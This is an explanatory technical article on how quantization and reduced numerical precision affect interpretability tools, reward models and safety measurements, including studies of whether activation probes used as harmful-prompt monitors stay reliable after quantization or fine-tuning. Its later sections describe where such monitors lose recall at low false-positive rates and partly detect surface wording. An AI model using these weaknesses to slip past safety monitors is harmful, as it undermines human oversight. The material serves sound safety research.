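# Do quantization and reduced precision change interpretability, reward-model and safety findings?

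## What does lower precision change inside a model?

A language model consists mostly of weights, which are numbers set during training. Its precision is the number format a computer uses to store those weights and compute with them. Quantization rounds the weights, and sometimes the intermediate results, to a small set of allowed values, with 256 values for 8 bits and 16 for 4 bits. People, including researchers and safety auditors, quantize models to save memory and run them faster. Many researchers and auditors then report what they found in the quantized model as a finding about the original. Whether such findings hold for the original has to be tested. Most of the direct evidence dates from 2025 and 2026 and comes from models with 10 billion parameters or fewer, often from single-author preprints.

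Suppose an auditor wants to examine a model with 70 billion weights on a GPU with 80 GB of memory. At 16 bits (two bytes) per weight, the weights alone need about 140 GB, so they don't fit. At 8 bits they need 70 GB, which leaves only 10 GB for the many intermediate results that interpretability work also has to keep in memory. At 4.5 bits they need about 39 GB, which leaves about half the memory free. Real files are a little larger than these estimates. The documentation for llama.cpp's *quantize* tool, part of a popular program for running models locally, lists 43.1 GB for a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 in a common 4-bit format. The auditor therefore loads the 4.5-bit copy, in which every weight may differ slightly from the original.

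### Number formats

Models normally use floating-point numbers, which work like scientific notation in base 2. Each number has a sign, an exponent and a significand (or mantissa). The exponent bits fix the range, meaning how large or small a value can get, and the significand bits fix how finely the format separates neighbouring values. *Half-precision inference of AI weather prediction models* (2026) gives the limits of the three usual formats:

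| Format | Exponent bits | Stored significand bits | Largest value | Largest relative rounding error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fp32 | 8 | 23 | about 3 × 10³⁸ | about 0.000006% |
| fp16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | about 0.05% |
| bf16 | 8 | 7 | about 3 × 10³⁸ | about 0.4% |

fp16 and bf16 take the same memory and fail in different ways. A value above 65,504 becomes infinite in fp16, and a value below about 0.00006 loses precision. bf16 has the range of fp32, so overflow is rarely a worry, but it rounds eight times as coarsely as fp16. Between 1 and 2 it has only 128 values, about 0.008 apart, and the gaps widen as the values grow, so that a number near 300 can be off by as much as 1.

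bf16 has become the de facto standard for running language models, according to *ZipServ* (2026), and Llama 3, Qwen and Mistral all use it. When a study compares a quantized model with "full precision", then, the reference is in practice a bf16 or fp16 model and hardly ever an fp32 one. The name of a format also leaves open how the arithmetic runs. A typical bf16 operation on an NVIDIA GPU multiplies bf16 numbers but adds up the products in fp32. Under automatic mixed precision, another common mode that *Half-precision inference of AI weather prediction models* describes, the stored weights stay in fp32 and the software switches to 16-bit values just for particular steps of the computation.

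### Rounding to a grid, and why outliers matter

Below 16 bits, most methods store a small integer for each weight, plus a scale that many weights share and that turns the integers back into real values. Round-to-nearest (RTN) is the simplest quantizer: it moves each value to the closest grid point. In the symmetric form that Czakó, Kertész and Szénási (2025), in *Turning LLM Activations Quantization-Friendly*, write out for *b* bits, the largest value fixes the step Δ between grid points:

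$$\Delta = \frac{\max |w|}{2^{b-1}-1}, \qquad \hat{w} = \Delta \cdot \mathrm{round}\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right)$$

With 4 bits the denominator is 7, so the grid has 15 points, from −7Δ to 7Δ. The symmetric version leaves the sixteenth code unused. If the weights are 0.70, −0.31, 0.12 and 0.04, the largest is 0.70 and the step Δ is 0.1. Adding a fifth weight of 2.1 raises the step to 0.3.

| Original weight | Rounded at step 0.1 | Rounded at step 0.3 |
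|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| −0.31 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| 0.12 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.10 | not in the group | 2.10 |

The smallest weight already rounded to zero at step 0.1. The outlier raises the step to 0.3, which also rounds 0.12 to zero and takes 0.10 off the largest of the original four weights. If every input to these four weights equals 1, they should together contribute 0.55 to the layer's output, but they contribute 0.50 at step 0.1 and 0.30 at step 0.3. The outlier itself has no rounding error, so all the error is in the other four weights.

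If rounding errors are spread evenly over one step of size Δ, their variance is Δ²/12, so tripling the step multiplies the variance by nine. Kurt (2026) notes in *Which Quantization Should I Use?* that one additional bit cuts the variance to roughly a quarter, though real weights depart from the even-spread assumption.

The problem shrinks when fewer weights share a scale. If 2.1 is in a different group, the original four weights get their step of 0.1 back. Practical 4-bit formats therefore give each group of 32 to 128 weights its own scale, so an outlier reduces precision only in its own group. The scales also take up memory. A 16-bit scale adds an eighth of a bit per weight in groups of 128 and half a bit in groups of 32, so a "4-bit" model with groups of 32 needs 4.5 bits per weight.

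Activations, the vectors of numbers that the model computes at each layer and token position, are harder to quantize than weights because they have much worse outliers. Czakó and colleagues recorded activations in Llama-2-7B and found values above 1,000 in a few places, alongside milder outliers that recur in the same few coordinates for every token. They used only one model and a 128-token sample, but the pattern agrees with earlier work. In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) counted about 150,000 outliers per sequence in models of 6.7 billion parameters, all in six coordinates. Plain 8-bit rounding, with a single scale for each whole matrix, handled such outliers poorly, raising a 13-billion-parameter model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, from 12.45 to 19.08. Under the same rounding, the 6.7-billion-parameter model had a lower perplexity of 14.59.

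### How the common methods differ

Dettmers and colleagues addressed this problem with LLM.int8(). It multiplies most weights and activations in 8 bits, with a separate scale for each row of activations and each column of weights, and multiplies the few outlier coordinates (about 0.1% of the total) separately in 16 bits. The 13-billion-parameter model's perplexity returned to 12.45.

NF4, which Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023) introduced in *QLoRA*, uses an unevenly spaced grid. Trained weights roughly follow a bell curve, so NF4 places its 16 levels at quantiles of the normal distribution, close together near zero and sparse at the extremes. Each block of 64 weights has its own scale, and quantizing the scales too reduces their storage from 0.5 to 0.127 bits per weight. The levels were meant to represent equal shares of the weights. Yoshida (2023), in *NF4 Isn't Information Theoretically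 Optimal (and that's Good)*, showed that the shares are not exactly equal, because the distribution of the scaled weights depends on the block size, and that grids with exactly equal shares perform worse.

*GPTQ* (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) keeps an ordinary grid but changes how it rounds weights to it. It quantizes a weight matrix column by column, and after each column it adjusts the remaining weights to keep the layer's output on a small set of calibration text as close as possible to the original. Suppose the last two inputs in the example above are nearly always equal. Rounding 0.12 to 0.10 loses 0.02, so GPTQ adds about 0.02 to the next weight, and 0.04 becomes 0.06, which rounds to 0.10. The two weights now add up to 0.20, compared with 0.16 originally and 0.10 under RTN. GPTQ's output is closer to the original than RTN's, even though the last weight moves further from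 its original value than it does under RTN.

*AWQ* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2023) observes that the weights that multiply large activations matter most. It scales those weights up before rounding and scales the matching activations down by the same factor, which leaves the exact product unchanged but reduces the rounding error. For example, doubling a weight of 0.04 gives 0.08, which rounds to 0.10, and halving the input makes the effective weight 0.05. On OPT-6.7B, an older open model, with 3-bit weights, doubling the most important 1% of channels lowered perplexity from 23.54 to 11.92, compared with 10.86 for the fp16 original.

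The GGUF k-quant formats used by llama.cpp store scales at two levels. In the 4-bit type, each super-block of 256 weights is divided into blocks of 32. Each block has a 6-bit scale and a 6-bit minimum, and the whole super-block shares two 16-bit numbers. The total is 4.5 bits per weight, according to the llama.cpp source code. The popular Q4_K_M build keeps some matrices at higher precision, which brings it to 4.89 bits per weight on Llama-3.1-8B.

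So the weight 0.04 can become 0, 0.05 or 0.10 depending on the method, even with 4 bits and the same step size. "The 4-bit version" of a model can mean any of several models with different rounding errors, and GPTQ copies also vary with their calibration text. Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026) point out in *The Vulnerability Window* that the usual one-line setting for 4-bit loading in the bitsandbytes library defaults to FP4 unless the user asks for NF4, which has a different 4-bit grid.

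### What stays at 16 bits, and what only looks like 4 bits

NF4, GPTQ and AWQ quantize only the weights. A model quantized this way and labeled W4A16 has 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations. QLoRA converts each weight matrix back to bf16 just before using it and then multiplies in bf16, so the activations a researcher records are in an ordinary 16-bit format. They still differ from the original model's activations because they were computed with rounded weights, and the differences carry over from each layer to the next.

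Weight-and-activation methods, such as W8A8 or W4A4, also round activations to a coarse grid. This can speed up the arithmetic, but activation outliers then determine the grid's step size. Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, give each token its own step size, but one large coordinate can still cause many small ones in the same vector to round to zero. Weight-only rounding does not cause this loss directly. In practice, the two kinds of method overlap a little. Kurt classes the llama.cpp formats as weight-only, but some llama.cpp routines briefly convert activations to 8 bits inside a single operation.

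Many experiments simulate quantization instead of running a low-bit build. Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, rounds the weights of two small models to 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4 bits, then writes the rounded values back into ordinary floating-point matrices. The model runs in the same software as before, so only the weights change, and the experimenter can try bit widths that few people deploy. But Duan's quantizer uses one scale for each output channel, which can span thousands of weights, while NF4 uses one per 64 weights and Q4_K one per 32. A 4-bit model simulated this way will usually have larger rounding errors than a deployed 4-bit build of the same model, and it leaves out any effects of the low-bit routines themselves. Sathyanarayanan and Xu compared their setting with the published examples of a deployment toolkit, found no exact match, and do not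 claim that their results carry over to deployed models.

### What researchers measure

Most interpretability tools read or change activations. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, trained on activations to detect some property. For example, *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) trains probes to recognise harmful prompts from the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. The usual score is AUC, the chance that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

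A feature direction is a direction in activation space associated with a concept or behaviour. A common way to find one for refusal is to subtract the average activation on harmless prompts from the average on harmful prompts. Researchers then add this direction to the activations, or remove it, and check whether the model refuses more or less often.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are networks that express an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. The SAE that Duan applied to Gemma-2-2B has 16,384 features for activations of 2,304 numbers, and most features are zero at any one token. Activation patching tests whether an activation causes a behaviour. The researcher replaces an activation in one run with the activation from another and checks whether the behaviour changes to match.

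The remaining two measurements concern outputs. Reward models score answers, often to help train another model. The reward margin is the score of the answer humans preferred minus the score of the one they rejected, so a positive margin means the reward model's ranking matches the human label. The refusal rate is the share of prompts that a model declines to answer.

Only some rounding error changes these measurements. A linear probe scores an activation by taking its dot product with a fixed vector, so error perpendicular to that vector has no effect on the score, however large it is. Even a small error along the vector can change the classification of an example near the decision boundary. Similarly, a reward model's preference between two responses reverses only when quantization changes the sign of the difference between their scores.

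### Flip, churn and shift

Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 test items right at full precision. After quantization, 5 of the right answers turn wrong and 5 of the wrong answers turn right, so the score is still 80. A flip is an item whose label or preference differs between the full-precision and quantized models, so this example has 10 flips. Churn, the share of items that flip in either direction, is 10%. Shift, the net change in the measured rate after opposite flips cancel, is zero.

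Churn is never smaller than the change in accuracy but can be much larger, and it can't be worked out from the two overall scores alone. Shewale and colleagues found a case where the changes almost cancelled out. They quantized a reward model based on Llama-3.2-1B from bf16 to NF4 and ran it on 2,985 pairs of answers. Sixty correct preferences became wrong and 59 wrong ones became correct, so accuracy fell only from 88.41% to 88.38%, while churn was 4.0%.

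Shift matters for a claim about an overall rate, such as "this model refuses 90% of harmful requests", while churn matters for a claim about a single request, such as "this model refuses this request". Neither is automatically an effect of precision, since two runs of the same unquantized model can also disagree, for example because the software samples its answers at random. A study needs to measure this background disagreement, called the noise floor, before it can attribute a small churn figure to quantization.

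### Three study designs

Two studies can both report "probe accuracy on a 4-bit model" but measure different things. In the transfer design, researchers fit a tool on the full-precision model and apply it unchanged to the quantized one. Both of Duan's papers use this design, one with frozen probes and the other with a frozen SAE. It matches a common deployment situation, where a company builds a monitor once and later serves a quantized copy of the model. A drop in performance shows that the tool no longer fits the model, but the information it was built to read may still be there.

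In the refitting design, researchers retrain the tool on the quantized model's own activations. Say a probe has an AUC of 0.95 at full precision and 0.88 when transferred to the quantized model. If a refitted probe returns to 0.95, a linear probe can still read the property, and only the best direction for reading it has moved. If the refitted probe also reaches only 0.88, the quantized model has probably lost some information about the property, at least in a form that a linear probe can use. Duan made this comparison for fine-tuned models, where retrained probes recovered most of the loss. A high score from a refitted probe does not show whether the old probe still works.

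A researcher may also draw a conclusion from the quantized model alone, as the auditor with the 80 GB card does. The auditor may find a refusal direction in the 4-bit copy, confirm it by patching and measure its effect on the refusal rate, and these findings can all be accurate for the copy. But there is no full-precision result for comparison, so churn and shift are both unknown. To extend the findings to the original model, the auditor has to rely on comparisons from other, mostly much smaller, models or find enough memory to run at least some of the items at 16 bits.

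## Is bf16 precise enough for these measurements?

Running some of the items at 16 bits gives the auditor a reference, but a bf16 model also has rounding errors. Although these errors barely change an average over hundreds of examples, they can erase a small difference on a single example or change most of a long generated answer. A researcher may then mistake these changes for effects of quantization.

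### How far apart bf16 values are

The gap between neighbouring bf16 values doubles at every power of two. Gao and Gao (2026), in *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, give the gap near a value *x* as

$$u(x) = 2^{\lfloor \log_2 |x| \rfloor - 7}$$

where the half-brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. Take a logit of 20, a logit being the score a model gives a possible next token before it turns scores into probabilities. The base-2 logarithm of 20 is about 4.3, which rounds down to 4, so the gap is 2⁻³, or 0.125. For fp16 the 7 in the formula becomes 10, and for fp32 it becomes 23.

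| Quantity | Size | Gap in bf16 | Gap in fp16 | Gap in fp32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward score | 8 to 16 | 0.0625 | about 0.008 | about 0.000001 |
| Logit | 16 to 32 | 0.125 | about 0.016 | about 0.000002 |
| Residual-stream coordinate | 512 to 1,024 | 4 | 0.5 | about 0.00006 |

The grid is visible in real outputs. Bakshi (2025), in *Logit Divergence Between Models Differently Converted to torch.bfloat16*, printed logits such as 8.4375, 12.3125 and 15.75, all multiples of 0.0625. When Bakshi converted one model to bf16 in two different ways, only about 35% of the logits matched exactly, and the average difference was about 0.08.

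Patching experiments often report a logit difference, the logit of the correct answer minus that of a wrong one. If the two logits are 20.05 and 20.00, both round to 20 in bf16 and the difference of 0.05 disappears. If they are 20.08 and 20.03, they round to 20.125 and 20, and the difference comes out as 0.125. In fp16 it comes out as about 0.047 in both cases. If logits are equally likely to fall anywhere between adjacent bf16 values, a true difference of 0.05 comes out as zero 60% of the time and as 0.125 the other 40%, which averages to 0.05. A mean over many prompts can therefore be right even though every individual measurement is wrong, but ranking attention heads by effects of this size on one prompt would not work.

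Doing the final subtraction in fp32 helps only if the logits have not already been rounded to bf16. If two logits have both been rounded to 20, their difference is zero in any format. The researcher therefore has to keep the logits in fp32. This adds little computation, because a GPU usually adds up the products of a bf16 multiplication in fp32 already and rounds only the result. The same applies to the reward head, the last layer of a reward model, which turns the final activation into a score. Two answers that should score 10.03 and 10.01 both score 10 in bf16, while an fp32 head can separate them. This matters most for pairs with a reward margin near zero.

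An fp32 head can't undo rounding in earlier layers. If a residual-stream coordinate is 1,000 and ten layers in a row each add 1.5, every sum rounds from 1,001.5 back to 1,000, so the head receives 1,000 instead of 1,015. Only rare outlier coordinates, like those in Llama-2-7B, get this large.

### Why the same model gives different outputs

Rounding also makes a sum depend on the order of addition. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li et al., 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in bf16. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and then adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1, and then adding 0.0027 gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1. In fp32 both orders happen to give the same result.

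A layer sums thousands of products, and the software splits each sum across the GPU's processors. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a technical post from an AI company, identifies batch size, the number of requests the GPU processes together, as the usual cause of varying outputs in ordinary text generation. A server groups a user's request with whatever else has arrived, and a different batch size leads the software to split the sums differently. The post rejects the common explanation that outputs vary because the processors finish in random order, since repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same data gives identical bits every time.

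Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B-A22B 1,000 times at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most probable token, and got 80 different answers. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The company rewrote the GPU routines (kernels) to add numbers in the same order however many requests are processed together, and all 1,000 answers were then identical. In a speed test on an 8-billion-parameter model, generation took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding this method to SGLang, a program for serving models. These kernels make bf16 results repeatable but no more accurate, and the results can still change with a different GPU model or software version.

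In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (NeurIPS), Yuan and colleagues measured how much results vary with hardware and batch size. They ran four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters in 12 set-ups, covering every combination of two GPU types, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. The two DeepSeek models write out long reasoning before they answer. The table gives the standard deviation across the set-ups on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, at temperature zero. The length figures are averages over the problems.

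| Model | Accuracy, bf16 / fp16 / fp32 (percentage points) | Answer length, bf16 / fp16 / fp32 (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 / 5.74 / 0 | 9,190 / 5,990 / 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 / 6.00 / 0 | 9,349 / 7,822 / 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 / 0 / 0 | 211 / 48 / 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 / 1.30 / 0 | 119 / 50 / 0 |

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so a single answer moves accuracy by 3.3 points. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the standard deviation of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's accuracy was about 1 point in both bf16 and fp16. The texts varied far more than the scores. In bf16, over 90% of that model's MATH500 answers diverged at some point between set-ups, compared with 2.2% in fp32. A single near-tie between two words can make answers diverge, because everything the model writes afterwards builds on the word it picked. In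 one case, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one set-up, while in another both were at about 46.6% and "have" came out just ahead.

Running everything in fp32 roughly doubles memory and time compared with bf16. To reduce memory use, Yuan and colleagues proposed LayerCast, which stores weights in bf16 and converts each one to fp32 just before using it. With LayerCast, fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged, and memory use was 34% lower than in full fp32.

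This snowballing affects refusal rates, which depend on text the model generates, but not probe scores or patching effects on a fixed text, where the researcher supplies the tokens. To measure the noise floor for refusals, a researcher can run the bf16 model on the same prompts at two batch sizes and count how many responses switch between refusing and complying. An 8-bit copy can serve as a further control.

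### The same weights in two programs

Reinforcement learning is a harder test of bf16. The model writes answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. Most systems generate the answers with a fast program such as vLLM and recompute the token probabilities in separate training software. Both programs use the same weights, so their probabilities should agree, but they can differ because the programs round at different points.

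In *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured this disagreement in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. It grew with the length of the answer and was about 24 times smaller in fp16 than in bf16. They then trained the model on 1,460 problems that it already solved in 20% to 80% of attempts, so a sound method should get close to 100%. With a standard method in bf16, accuracy peaked at 73% in one training framework and 84% in another, then collapsed. With fp16 for both training and sampling, it reached about 99%. Training in bf16 and sampling in fp32 was also stable, but sampling took nearly three times as long. Before this training, the format hardly affected the model's ability. On AMC 2023, another mathematics competition, it scored 50.4% in bf16, 50.6% in fp16 and 51.5% in fp32.

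Qi and colleagues blamed bf16 and proposed a return to fp16. Other groups confirmed that fp16 reduces the disagreement. In *Relax* (2026), fp16 cut the average log-probability gap on Qwen3-4B from 0.0122 to 0.0016, although the bf16 run ended with a similar reward. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also reports a smaller gap with fp16 on Qwen-3-8B.

It is less clear whether bf16 itself causes the collapse. *Beyond Precision* (2026) reports that switching to fp16 did not prevent it, and recommends adjusting the learning rate during training. In *Closing the BF16–FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding*, Nazemi, Rybakov and colleagues (2026) saw bf16 training collapse only when vLLM's compiler optimizations were on. Turning them off prevented the collapse and added less than 2% to the time per step. In *Where Rounding Happens Matters*, Ke, Cai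 and Wang (2026) changed only the training software, keeping intermediate values of the position encoding in fp32 as vLLM does. This prevented collapse in all four Qwen-family models they trained, even though it removed only 3% to 22% of the disagreement in the three models where they measured it. These results suggest that the collapse comes from a mismatch between the training and inference software, which bf16 makes worse and fp16 often hides.

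Ke and colleagues also found that keeping a different step in fp32 increased the disagreement by about 11% on Qwen3-8B-Base, so extra precision in the wrong place can make the problem worse. Interpretability researchers can run into the same problem without training a model. Activations recorded in Hugging Face Transformers may differ slightly from those of the deployed model in vLLM, even when both run the same bf16 weights.

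Reinforcement learning also complicates the choice of reference. Training keeps an fp32 master copy of the weights and rounds it to bf16 to generate answers. Nazemi and colleagues calculated that a typical weight in their model must move by about 0.00006 before its bf16 version changes, while one training step moves it by about 0.000001. After four steps, 98.8% of the bf16 weights still had their original values, compared with 90.8% in fp16. This slowed bf16 training even when the training and generation programs computed identical probabilities. Rounding up or down at random, with odds set by the distance to each neighbouring bf16 value, closed the gap. Switching to fp16 also worked on their smaller models, but a 397-billion-parameter model often exceeded fp16's range.

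Because so many updates disappear in rounding, the master copy and its bf16 version can become quite different models. Gao and Gao found fp32 masters that scored 12 to 50 points below the bf16 copies made from them. For a model trained this way, the fp32 weights aren't automatically the better reference, because the bf16 copy generated the answers that training rewarded and is usually the one people deploy.

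### Direct comparisons with fp32

Few researchers have run an interpretability tool in both bf16 and fp32, and the clearest results concern sparse autoencoders (SAEs). *Gemma Scope* (2024), which introduced a large set of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, compares fp32 with bf16 for both the SAE and the language model. The choice of precision hardly changed the trade-off between how few features are active and how well the SAE's output can replace the original activation. These results are averages, so individual features may still have changed.

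*How Small Can We Go?* (Yeung, 2026) looked at individual features in GPT-2 small. An SAE trained on fp32 activations gave nearly the same feature values on activations from a bf16 run, with a correlation of 0.998. But a new SAE trained on the bf16 activations recovered only about half of the original features, where a feature counted as recovered if some feature in the new SAE correlated with it above 0.9.

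| Change before retraining | Original features recovered |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| One value in a million moved by the smallest fp32 step | 70.5% |
| Activations stored in fp16 | 60.6% |
| Activations stored in bf16 | 55.6% |
| Model run in bf16 | 49.7–51.2% |
| New random seed | 23.0% |

Nearly 30% of the features disappear after a change far too small to remove any information, so much of the loss under bf16 probably reflects how unstable SAE training is. Most of the features lost to that tiny change had only shifted. With a threshold of 0.7, the share that survives rises from 70.5% to 89.8%. Yeung's training runs were short, and SAEs trained from different seeds matched more closely after longer training. On this evidence, bf16 is precise enough for applying an existing SAE. Showing that a retrained SAE has lost a feature because of precision requires a comparison with a second seed.

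There appears to be no published comparison of activation patching on the same model in bf16 and fp32. The closest work is *PAHQ* by Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), which speeds up an automated search for the connections in GPT-2 that matter for a task. It keeps the attention head under test in fp32 and lowers the precision of the other heads. With those at 16 bits, the search scored an AUC of 0.96 at identifying the known connections, against 0.97 to 0.98 for the original method. This is only weak evidence about patching entirely in bf16, because the head under test stayed in fp32. Wang and colleagues attribute failures at 8 bits to small patching effects rounding to zero, and the logit example above shows that this can also happen in bf16.

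Documentation for interpretability libraries warns about precision but doesn't report how much it changes an explanation. Bergson's *Numerical Stability*, the guidance for a library that computes a separate gradient for each training example, notes that some models give inconsistent gradients when examples share a batch. The library includes a test that recommends a different attention routine or, if necessary, fp32. On a 1-billion-parameter model, full fp32 with that routine took 141 seconds instead of 46, while a variant that multiplies at reduced precision took 54. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* warns about mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many sub-networks. A tiny error can change which sub-networks a token goes through, so *Special Cases* suggests using higher precision or skipping the library's optional preprocessing of the weights.

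Probes also lack a direct comparison, but a rough calculation suggests that storing their inputs in bf16 does little harm. Suppose a probe adds up 4,096 products of about 0.01 each, and rounding changes each one by about 0.2%. If the errors are independent, they mostly cancel and shift the score by only about 0.001. Outliers can cause larger shifts, because a coordinate near 1,000 can be off by 2, which changes the score by 0.02 even if the probe weight on it is 0.01. This calculation leaves out errors from earlier layers, and estimating those requires an fp32 run.

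## Do probes stay accurate on a quantized model?

Probes mostly stay accurate. On the small models that researchers have tested, a linear probe trained at full precision ranks prompts almost as well on an 8-bit or 4-bit copy. There is less evidence on whether the probe's threshold, the score above which it raises an alarm, still works on the copy, and almost none on how many harmful prompts the probe catches when false alarms have to be very rare.

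### How often verdicts flip without quantization

*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) directly compares probes in fp32 and 16-bit formats, and its results agree with the rough calculation for bf16. Khatri trained 768 probes on activations from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B to recognise positive film reviews or spam messages, then tested each probe, unchanged, on activations from other runs of the same model in fp32, bf16 or fp16, with batch sizes of 4, 8 or 16. For probes that read the last token of the prompt, accuracy changed by at most 0.47 percentage points, and about one in 1,300 classifications flipped.

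Probe verdicts were less stable on text the model was generating. By the twentieth generated token, 2.8% of verdicts differed between two runs, although accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. Nearly all of these differences arose because the runs had generated different text. Where both runs had produced the same tokens, 0.15% of verdicts flipped, compared with 12.9% where the tokens differed. A quantized model also writes different answers from the original, so a fair test of a probe has to run both models on the same text.

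These figures give a noise floor for probes, but the fp32 runs of the two larger models used a different GPU, so some comparisons changed the hardware as well as the format. Spam and film reviews are also fairly easy to classify, and a harder safety task would put more examples near the threshold.

### The largest test of quantized models

In *Do Safety Monitors Stay Reliable After an Update?*, the current version of the activation-monitor study, Duan (2026) trained probes on bf16 activations from Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The probes were trained for four tasks: detecting harmful requests, detecting personal information, telling unsafe prompts from safe ones that merely sound unsafe, and recognising high-stakes situations in texts built from templates. Most tasks had 1,000 examples, with 30% held back for testing. The probes read the last token of the prompt at six layers, with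 five probes per layer, each trained on a different random subset of the training examples.

Duan then froze the probes and changed the models in twelve ways. Five were quantization methods: INT8, NF4, GPTQ, AWQ and W8A8. The other seven used LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights while the original weights stay fixed. Six of these came from three sets of added weights (for general instructions, refusals and the removal of personal information), each tested once as a separate add-on and once merged into the model. The seventh was QLoRA, which trains the added weights on top of an NF4 model. Each row of the table pools the results for all tasks, layers and probes.

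| Change to the model | Comparisons | Median AUC change | AUC fell by 0.05 or more | AUC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INT8 or NF4 | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| GPTQ or AWQ (Qwen only) | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| W8A8 (Qwen only) | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA, separate | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA on NF4 | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

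An AUC change of −0.002 means that, out of 1,000 random pairs of one positive and one negative example, the probe puts about two more in the wrong order. The drop is probably real, since AUC moved by at most 0.0005 in Khatri's runs without quantization, but it is too small to matter for most purposes. AUC fell by 0.05 or more in only 16 of the 840 quantization comparisons (1.9%), none of which involved the high-stakes templates.

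The 840 comparisons are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they come from only seven quantized models, two made from Gemma and five from Qwen, and the five probes at each layer share most of their training data. Duan gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.2% to 3.1% for the rate of large losses, but this treats the comparisons as independent, so the real uncertainty is wider. The published figures also pool INT8 with NF4, so large losses could be more common at 4 bits than the pooled rate shows. But even if all seven large losses in the pooled row were on NF4 models, they would make up only 2.9% of the NF4 comparisons.

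Fine-tuning did far more damage, although retrained probes recovered a median of 98% of the loss. QLoRA did worse than LoRA, but the difference between 54% and 43% doesn't isolate the effect of QLoRA's 4-bit NF4 base. The QLoRA model was trained only on refusals, while the LoRA rows average over three kinds of training data.

Further training does not always make a probe useless either. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for harmful requests on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, then applied them unchanged to two successors of each model: the developer's chat version and a version trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. On a test set whose safe prompts contain alarming words, the probes beat a classifier that saw only the prompt text by 0.15 to 0.20 AUC. On another set, the advantage was 0.03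 to 0.20, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

These probes therefore partly detect wording, which doesn't change with the model's precision. A probe that relies on wording could do well on a quantized copy even if quantization had removed subtler information about intent. Duan reports no text-only classifier for comparison, so the benchmark results don't rule this out.

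### Rare false alarms

A company that screens millions of prompts can't use a monitor that flags 10% of the harmless ones. It needs a low false-positive rate (the share of negative examples wrongly flagged), and a monitor with a good AUC can still perform poorly at that rate. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) built probes with an average AUC above 0.91, but at a false-positive rate of 1%, the probes caught only about 43% of the high-stakes cases.

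Duan recorded recall, the share of positive examples caught, at false-positive rates of 1% and 5%. The published medians combine all twelve updates:

| Task | Change in recall at 1% false positives | Change in recall at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | −10.0 points | −8.7 points |
| High-stakes situations | −11.7 points | −6.9 points |
| Personal information | −6.7 points | −13.8 points |
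| Unsafe or only unsafe-sounding | −3.3 points | −1.7 points |

Two-thirds of the comparisons behind these medians involve fine-tuning, and Duan doesn't publish the figures for quantization alone. Quantization barely changed AUC, so its effect on recall may well be much smaller, but that is a guess. Recall would also be a coarse measurement here, because a test set of 300 examples, half of them negative, allows only one or two false alarms at a 1% rate. A single high-scoring negative example can therefore change recall a lot.

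### Why small errors mostly cancel

Because a linear probe's score is a dot product, an error **e** in the activation changes it by

$$\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{e} = \|\mathbf{w}\| \, \|\mathbf{e}\| \cos\theta$$

where **w** is the vector of probe weights and θ is the angle between it and the error. In a space with *d* dimensions, a randomly chosen direction is nearly perpendicular to any fixed one, and cos θ is typically about 1/√*d*. With 4,096 dimensions that is 1/64.

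Say an activation has 4,096 dimensions and length 100, and quantization adds an error of length 10 in a random direction. If the probe's weight vector has length 1, its score typically changes by about 10/√4096, or 0.16. Suppose the average harmful prompt scores 4 points higher than the average harmless one, and the threshold is halfway between them. A change of 0.16 then matters only for prompts that were already very close to the threshold, so an error 10% as long as the activation changes almost no verdicts.

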